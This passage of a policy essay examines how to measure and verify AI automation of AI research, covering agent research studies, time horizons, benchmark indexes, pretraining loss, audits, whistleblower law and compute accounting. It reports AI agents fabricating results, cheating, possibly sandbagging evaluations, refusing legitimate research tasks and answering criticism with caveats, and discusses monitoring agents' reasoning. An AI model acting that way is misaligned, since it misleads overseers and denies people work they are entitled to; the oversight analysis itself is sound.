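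Both papers were rejected, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on poor data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

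The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and identified many of the faults that the authors later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and collected predictions beforehand. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", so the result was not certain in advance.

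Blind peer review would remove some of the bias but add a lot of noise. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a different committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that got in.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon summarises many tests as a length of time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has models attempt the same ones. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. The fitted curve has roughly this form:

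chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and a *b* of 1, a model would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. A model with a horizon of a week is therefore not reliable for a week's work, because it would fail half of the tasks of that length. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model may finish much faster.

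*Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) traces the horizon from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR updated its measurements in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

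The update also included work that depends on judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons look much shorter on real work inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If the same kind of curve applied, the horizon would be between two and three hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure for Astra.

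In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that the best-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. That may be right, but the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable. An employee who knows the company's code may finish a task much faster than an outsider hired for a test, so the same task would count as shorter. OpenAI's figures also cover a mixture of everyday work, and a single average would hide large differences between kinds of work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

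### Why the results differ

| | Goal | Who writes the code | Who judges | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Raise a score on a set problem | A separate agent | A scoring program | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method that raises set scores | The model | Set measures, then human checks for luck and copying | 15% of the human method's gain |
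| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | The model | Authors who had studied the same question | Two rejections |

The studies used different models, but this explains little of the difference in their results. Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best experts. The same model could therefore nearly match experts at improving a known score and still fail badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

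Other projects with clear goals have also gone well. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to find a better mix of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the model's average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mix that people had developed with more than 200,000 H100-hours of experiments. Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models measured success by the share of the performance gap between a weak and a strong model that a method closed. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while the best human method closed 23%, according to *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*.

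Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a clear goal directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts it was competing with had known how the scoring worked. But the older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so the gap between the two models stayed about the same.

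The division of labour mattered fairly little. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code on the TasteVal tasks, its multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84, a difference well within the noise. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't fail at coding either. In Epoch AI's test, however, even models that knew the method had trouble making it work.

The choice of judge can also change the result. A scoring program is consistent and costs little to run, but it can't measure whether a finding was worthwhile. AI reviewers can read a whole paper, but they may not notice when experiments weren't run as described. *Into the Unknown* cites a study that found made-up or invalid results in about 80% of coding agents' research tasks. Human experts also disagree with one another. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, in which the model must pick the proposal that experienced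 researchers preferred. Other researchers would agree with the official answers only about 77% of the time. Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An agency would learn most by running both kinds of test. It could cheaply track every new model with a scoring program, and have experts grade a few projects each year to see whether models were catching up at open-ended research. If they did catch up, one of the main reasons to expect people to remain necessary would disappear.

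### People, AI and mixed teams

A company deciding whether it still needs its researchers would care more about whether people improve on AI alone than about whether AI beats a person. Chan and colleagues suggest randomised trials that compare AI systems, people and teams of both. Suppose people alone score 50 on a research task, AI alone scores 60 and mixed teams score 80, so people still contribute a lot. If AI alone later scores 90 and mixed teams score 91, a company could drop the people and lose almost nothing. A shrinking gap between mixed teams and AI alone would therefore be an early warning of full automation.

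TasteVal doesn't quite provide this comparison. Its experts were already part of a mixed team, since an AI agent wrote all their code, but they could not ask a model for ideas, which most researchers would now do. An expert who worked with Opus 5.5 might have beaten both the experts and the model in the study.

Chan and colleagues also propose using such trials to compare safety research with work on more capable models. If AI alone matched teams of humans and AI at improving a model's scores but not at finding flaws in its behaviour, a company could automate its capabilities work much sooner than its safety work. Because these trials take far more effort than ordinary tests, an agency might run them once a year on a few tasks.

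### What a test cannot show

A high score on a test of AI research ability doesn't show that a company uses the model for that research. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document about the model doesn't mention this work.

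Companies can also get more out of a model than an outside tester can. They have their own tools and far more compute than the one chip TasteVal allows, and they can run many experiments at once. Spending more on the model's thinking may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and the total cost rose by 53%, although the efficiency increase could have been due to chance. But real research less often has a clear score and requires more coordination with others, so a model could also do worse inside a company than in a test.

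GPT-6 Astra's result in Epoch AI's test shows that knowledge from training can easily look like invention. Astra did not cite published work as the basis for its method, but it had searched the starting code for the technique's name. Secret new tasks reduce this problem. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours on each of theirs and have not released them. An agency that tested a model on the developer's own servers would also need the developer to promise not to keep the tasks or train on them.

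A model might also do badly on these tests on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of this, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose, but the review found many cases of cheating. This check works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

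### Access and timing

A tester therefore needs more than the public version of a model, including access to the model's reasoning and a version that won't refuse legitimate research tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, which left a gap in their results. The tester should also know when the training data ends and be able to use the company's own scaffold, or at least compare results with it. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

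CAISI could afford this testing even on its current budget of $10 million. Six attempts at each TasteVal task with Opus 5.5 would cost about $14,000 at the average price. Twenty-four expert attempts would cost about $220,000, but the agency could reuse the human results as a comparison for several generations of models. Expert-graded projects would be harder to arrange because they need unpublished research and authors willing to spend days on grading.

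The British institute has already helped develop such methods. AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* presents a study, which the institute paid Epoch AI to carry out, of how researchers expect automation to go and how they would test for it. AISI staff also suggested the idea behind the project by Kirgis and colleagues, and supplied and graded one of the two research questions. Less is publicly known about CAISI's work. In 2024, under its old name, it worked with the British institute to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including on AI development. Since the administration restricted CAISI's publications in June 2026, outsiders have had little chance to learn whether it has done more.

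A test shortly before public release may come too late for internal deployment. In the imagined case of Heron, CAISI got the model two months after the company's researchers did. Over those two months, the best models would become about 60% more efficient at choosing experiments if TasteVal's recent trend continued.

Developers also have internal models that a pre-release test would miss. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when METR examined Anthropic's research this autumn, it saw scores for three internal models that were better than any public one. An agency could instead ask to test a model as soon as the company's researchers start using it, and again after any large improvement to the company's tools. A TasteVal run takes at most five days, so the company could finish one before giving the model to most of its staff.

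## Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up

If AI speeds up a company's research, the company's models should improve faster too. An agency could look for this faster improvement without knowing how many AI agents the company runs or who reviews their work. It could track an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of models), or the compute needed to reach a fixed score. It could also track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

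### Compute for a fixed score

Chan and colleagues would track how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same score. Suppose a score that took 10²⁵ FLOP of training last year now takes 2.5 × 10²⁴, a fourfold gain in efficiency, and that the usual gain was threefold a year. Because these gains multiply, the speeds should be compared by dividing the logarithms of the gains (ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26) rather than the gains themselves (4 / 3 = 1.33). Progress was therefore 26% faster than before.

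The excess could come from AI systems doing research, but also from a larger budget for experiments, more staff or better training data. There may also be no excess, because if both compute figures could be wrong by 30%, the error the European Commission accepts, the true gain could be anywhere from 2.2-fold to 7.4-fold. Outsiders' estimates can be even less accurate. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that people often overestimate the company's training compute, and that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models would fall below the usual American threshold.

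A company has exact figures, but the efficiency gain it measures still depends on the size of the models it compares. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company could therefore seem to have made a discovery when it had only trained larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, over small changes in scale, which would keep this distortion small. Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

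The best public record of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 recorded improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR had six AI models try to beat a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors need roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement.

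Anyone can see who made each improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, which is not true of improvements made inside a company. But the model has only 124 million parameters, and the record leaves out failed attempts, as 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* points out. Progress on frontier models could differ.

### Benchmark indexes

An index puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so it remains useful after models reach nearly 100% on the easy ones. For a study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI built a mathematics index with this formula:

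chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it 88%. Epoch AI then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to match its broader Epoch Capabilities Index.

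Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data from each of four measures and checked how well they predicted later models' results. The broad index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons showed a speed-up. The best predictions came from using one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

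The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to improve AI models at them through reinforcement learning, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up to April 2024, when the best score on the broad index began rising 90% faster. AI agents could do little research then, so they are unlikely to explain it. The index has risen at a fairly steady rate since, so IFP reported in August 2026 that the index showed no recent speed-up. In Anthropic's own tests, however, its Mythos models were on a new, higher trend line.

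In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried to reconcile the two in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* by splitting Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry's best score did not start rising faster a second time because Anthropic was still catching up with OpenAI. On this reading, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

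METR's study of Anthropic reached a different conclusion, attributing most of the company's roughly twofold speed-up to AI. It compared progress since October 2025 with the previous year and a half, and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. This is evidence against bigger training runs as the explanation, but not against better reinforcement learning methods.

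It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress is still faster than before or only jumped once. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. thezvi notes that a single jump would explain the data if only public models were counted. The evidence for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on unreleased models. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration.

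### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a base model to predict a huge amount of text, which they call pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it useful. They measure the base model's loss on text they have kept out of its training:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

*N* is the number of tokens in the test, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the right token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, for a typical probability of 40%. The model that began solving major open problems in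 mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, for a typical probability of 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's loss figures against the models' release dates and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the compute and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

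The factor of seven is so high largely because progress in the earlier period was slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2's base model was little better than GPT-4's, which was almost three years older. But loss had fallen by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most a year apart. The 2026 rate is at most about twice as fast as that.

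OpenAI may have been catching up after a long stall. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies had stopped seeing enough benefit from ever larger pretraining runs. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

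OpenAI's account is close to gw's. OpenAI attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part of it to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. OpenAI is in the best position to know, but it gave no figures for the split.

The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model with a loss of 0.88 on tokens averaging 4.8 bytes (0.18 per byte) is better than one with a loss of 0.80 on tokens averaging 4 bytes (0.20 per byte). If OpenAI did not correct for the change, its curve might understate progress in 2024, but that would not explain the sharp fall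 in 2026.

Companies can make their results comparable across tokenizers by reporting loss per byte, and they can agree on a common test. Microsoft has run its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. An agency could keep a secret sample of text and have every developer's base model predict it under supervision, so that no developer could train on it.

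### Why the measures disagree

On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
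|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agency that looked only at pretraining loss would have found almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above both. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss. Looking only at the index, the agency would have missed the stall in pretraining.

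The measures also have no natural units. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Loss has a similar problem, because part of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but an eighth if it were zero.

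Agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it seems when they rely on similar tests. The same post suggests that Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons may both have sped up in 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement. Naam found that in OpenAI's data on real work, the length of task its agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. An agency should therefore include at least one measure of real research work.

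### Tying a speed-up to AI labour

If AI labour caused a speed-up, the speed-up should follow heavy use of agents and be largest where agents do the most work. The 2024 acceleration came before agents were in heavy use. Anthropic's acceleration came at about the time this explanation predicts, but OpenAI also uses agents for much of its research and, on nostalgebraist's reading, its index scores have not begun to rise faster again. Either OpenAI has gained less from its agents, or something else explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

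A company could get better evidence by recording who proposed each improvement and then training a model without the ones that came from AI. In the earlier example, the company needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the score. If it needed 3 × 10²⁴ without AI's ideas, those ideas made training 1.2 times as efficient, which would account for much of the 1.33-fold excess. The comparison would miss any help AI gave people in testing their own ideas. It would also give AI full credit for ideas that people would soon have had anyway. The company could run the comparison on small models to save money, but some improvements only help large ones.

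An agency would also need records of compute and staffing to see what else had changed. Only the companies have most of this information, including the losses and scores of unreleased models, the dates when researchers started using them, and the results of failed experiments. Even full access might not settle the question. METR saw many such records at Anthropic, but much of the evidence fitted several explanations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report.

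All three measures show a speed-up only after it has begun. OpenAI's loss began falling faster around February 2026, and the public found out nine months later. Uncertainty in the scores adds to the delay. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a company's models had been improving by 15 points a year and the rate doubled, after three months they would be less than 4 points ahead of the old trend, a gap smaller than the 6.9-point width of that range.

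Loss is the earliest measure available. A company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, and Kaplan says the company can use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be. Anthropic's published curves end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. An agency that received such figures as soon as the company had them, rather than at release, could get a new data point every month or two.

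## Checking whether the reports are true

A developer that expects the government to act on high automation figures has a reason to report low ones. Investors give it a reason to report high ones, because a laboratory whose models do most of the research looks likely to pull ahead of its rivals. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI.

A company could do both at once without lying, by using a broad definition of automation for investors and a narrow one for the regulator. Anthropic's figures of more than 90% and 26% came from the same set of ratings. An examiner could therefore start by comparing a company's confidential filing with what it tells investors and asking it to explain any difference.

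Mistakes will probably be more common than lies. Software that sorts millions of computing jobs into categories will mislabel some. Random errors should raise a company's figure about as often as they lower it, so an examiner should look more closely at a company whose errors nearly all shift the figure in the same direction.

### Records and samples

Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to keep internal records that an examiner could use to check the developers' filings. A log of computing jobs shows when each job ran, how many chips it used and which person or agent submitted it.

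Examiners could not check every experiment, but a small random sample can reveal false labels. Suppose a company labels 5% of its experiments as human-directed when an agent chose them. An examiner who traces 60 randomly chosen experiments has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is mislabeled. Tracing an experiment means reading the messages that led to it and interviewing the employee named on it. Anyone who really directed an experiment should be able to explain why it was worth running.

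To check shares of compute, the examiner should give each job a chance of selection in proportion to the chip-hours it used. Giving every job an equal chance works badly because a few jobs can use much of the compute. If 100 of a company's 200,000 jobs used half its compute, an equal-chance sample of 300 jobs would probably include none of the 100.

IFP describes a more technical spot check, in which a computer automatically reruns a few jobs and compares the results with the company's records. As with tax audits, the chance of being checked deters cheating even in cases that are never inspected. A rerun could confirm that a job was the training run the company described, but it couldn't show who had thought of it.

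Sampling the log also won't reveal jobs that the company left out of it. No federal law yet requires developers to keep these records or show them to anyone. The nearest thing to an inspection so far is METR's study of Anthropic, in which the company chose what to supply and redact.

### Outside auditors and the White House Accord

The largest American developers have promised to hire auditors. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers at each company: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses them independently, and a board committee that hears from all of these people.

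The companies have since agreed to dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

The controls cover dangerous capabilities, alignment, and whether models break into systems they shouldn't. An auditor could therefore give a company a clean report without checking how much of its research AI does. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence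 Force"*.

Congress could make audits compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would. Lau and colleagues report that the June draft behind that bill would have required two audits a year and fined companies up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. They also say Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

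An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason not to ask awkward questions. To reduce this problem, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, and that the auditors be paid from that fund. It also proposes limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer, rotating auditors, and restricting job moves between auditors and the companies they examine.

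The group thinks there is no healthy market for such audits yet, so the government would do all the examinations at first. Later, each developer would also hire an accredited private auditor for each type of risk. In the last phase, each developer would have two private auditors for each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. If their findings differed sharply, the regulator would investigate. This is a good way to catch a lenient auditor, though it doubles the number of private auditors with access to the developer's secrets.

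### Examiners inside the companies

The Federal Reserve assigns teams of examiners to the largest American banks year-round. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a similar team for AI developers, alongside separate teams that test their models. The examiners might find that a company had never tested whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, while the testers might find that a model had crossed one and the company had done nothing.

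Resident examiners could see things that quarterly filings omit. They could attend the meetings where staff choose experiments, or notice that engineers had stopped reading an agent's code. They would also know whom to ask when a figure changed. But staff could move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and examiners who spend years with the same people may become too trusting. The group would therefore rotate government teams as well as private auditors.

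Inspectors who are in the right place may also fail to act on what they find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

No government examiners work inside AI companies on these terms today. IFP's proposal to place CAISI staff there would depend on the companies' consent, while bank examiners have a legal right to the information they need. On October 9 OpenAI said it was committed to embedding outside safety assessors and was finalising contracts with them, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Those assessors would be under contract to the company they were assessing.

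There needn't be many examiners. Thirty, with five at each of six companies, would cost about $14 million a year, based on the cost per employee implied by IFP's budget for CAISI. That is more than CAISI's current budget but tiny compared with what the companies spend on research.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

If a manager told staff to relabel AI agents' experiments as human-directed, the logs might look normal. The best chance of finding out would be for one of the staff to tell someone.

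American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that these laws don't cover many AI risks, because the conduct that worries employees is often still legal. It gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

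The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. The text published by the U.S. Congress would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or blacklist people for lawfully providing information about an "AI security vulnerability or AI violation". It also covers contractors and former employees. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that whistleblowers would need to have acted in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

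A violation includes failing to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An employee who exposed a false filing to the government would probably be protected, since knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. An employee who only thought the company had let its models do too much of the research would have to argue that this created a specific danger. A law requiring automation reports would make the second employee's position much clearer.

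Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried in September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent. It was still pending in November and will lapse on January 3 with the others. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or violate the law.

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had made public, but gave no details. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused the three of sharing confidential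 information with an outside safety organisation.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was "the way I communicated with METR", but was given no details and nothing in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job, and believes the real reason for the firing was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denies leaking OpenAI's intellectual property. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter from the three researchers. According to the letter, Balesni, at least, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

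Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, auditors learn much of what they know by talking to employees, who will say less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Later that month, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

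The whistleblower bill might not have helped the three researchers, because it is mainly meant to make it safe to report concerns to the government, and METR is a private organisation working with the company's permission. A law on audits could protect such employees by listing what they may tell an auditor and forbidding companies to punish them for it.

### When 30% of the compute is missing

An examiner can check a company's compute figures without relying on honest reports about individual jobs, because the uses have to add up to the chips' total capacity. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips, which could supply 216 million chip-hours over a 90-day quarter. The company reports using 151 million, or 70%, for training, experiments, customers and internal inference. The missing 65 million chip-hours equal about 30,000 chips running all quarter.

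This approach is called compute accounting. The question in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is whether the unexplained chip time would be enough to break the rules. Here it would be, because 30,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to train a model above the usual American threshold. They could also run a very large number of research agents.

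| Possible explanation | What the examiner would ask for |
|---|---|
| Chips broke down or stood idle between jobs | Repair records and the scheduler's log of idle time |
| 60,000 of the chips started work halfway through the quarter | Delivery and installation dates |
| The company kept spare chips for its customers' busiest hours | Customer use by hour |
| The company rented chips to somebody else | Contracts and bills |
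| Staff left out failed runs, data processing and other work that fitted no category | Job logs for the missing hours |
| The company counted operations and the examiner counted hours | The method behind each total |
| The company hid a training run or a group of research agents | Power readings, stored copies of models and interviews |

Several of the innocent explanations could easily be true at once. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) says that chip utilisation in training often approaches 80%, and that inference follows users' daily and weekly habits, so some chips are mostly idle at night. The examiner should first check that both sides are using the same units, because a chip that runs for an hour at 40% of its peak speed is busy for the whole hour but performs only 40% of the operations it could.

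The next step would be to check how much electricity the servers used. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kilowatts while training, although its maker rated it at 10.2. If all 12,500 of the company's servers had drawn 8.4 kilowatts, the total would have been 105 megawatts. If 30% had been idle, each drawing a fifth as much, the total would have been about 80 megawatts. An examiner who relied on the maker's rating would expect 128 megawatts from a fully busy cluster, and might wrongly conclude that one drawing 105 was partly idle.

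A reading near 80 megawatts would support the innocent explanations that involve idle chips. A reading near 105 would mean the chips were working, and the company would have to say what they were running. The examiner could pick 50 of the missing chip-hours at random and ask to see what ran in each.

A company whose figures add up to 100% could still be lying. It could exaggerate how much chip time a declared job needed and use the difference for something else. To catch this, an examiner would have to know how efficiently the job should have run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among the unsolved problems.

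The company might also have rented chips elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers work out each customer's total compute from allocation logs and bills, and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or accredited auditors. Providers would need to share information with each other to catch customers that split their work among several providers.

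### Telling training from inference

A cluster's job log normally shows whether each job was training or inference, but the company controls the log. Hardware signals such as power use offer a way to check it. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the cluster's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

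Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole facility, where an examiner could install a meter that the company doesn't control. When the company didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

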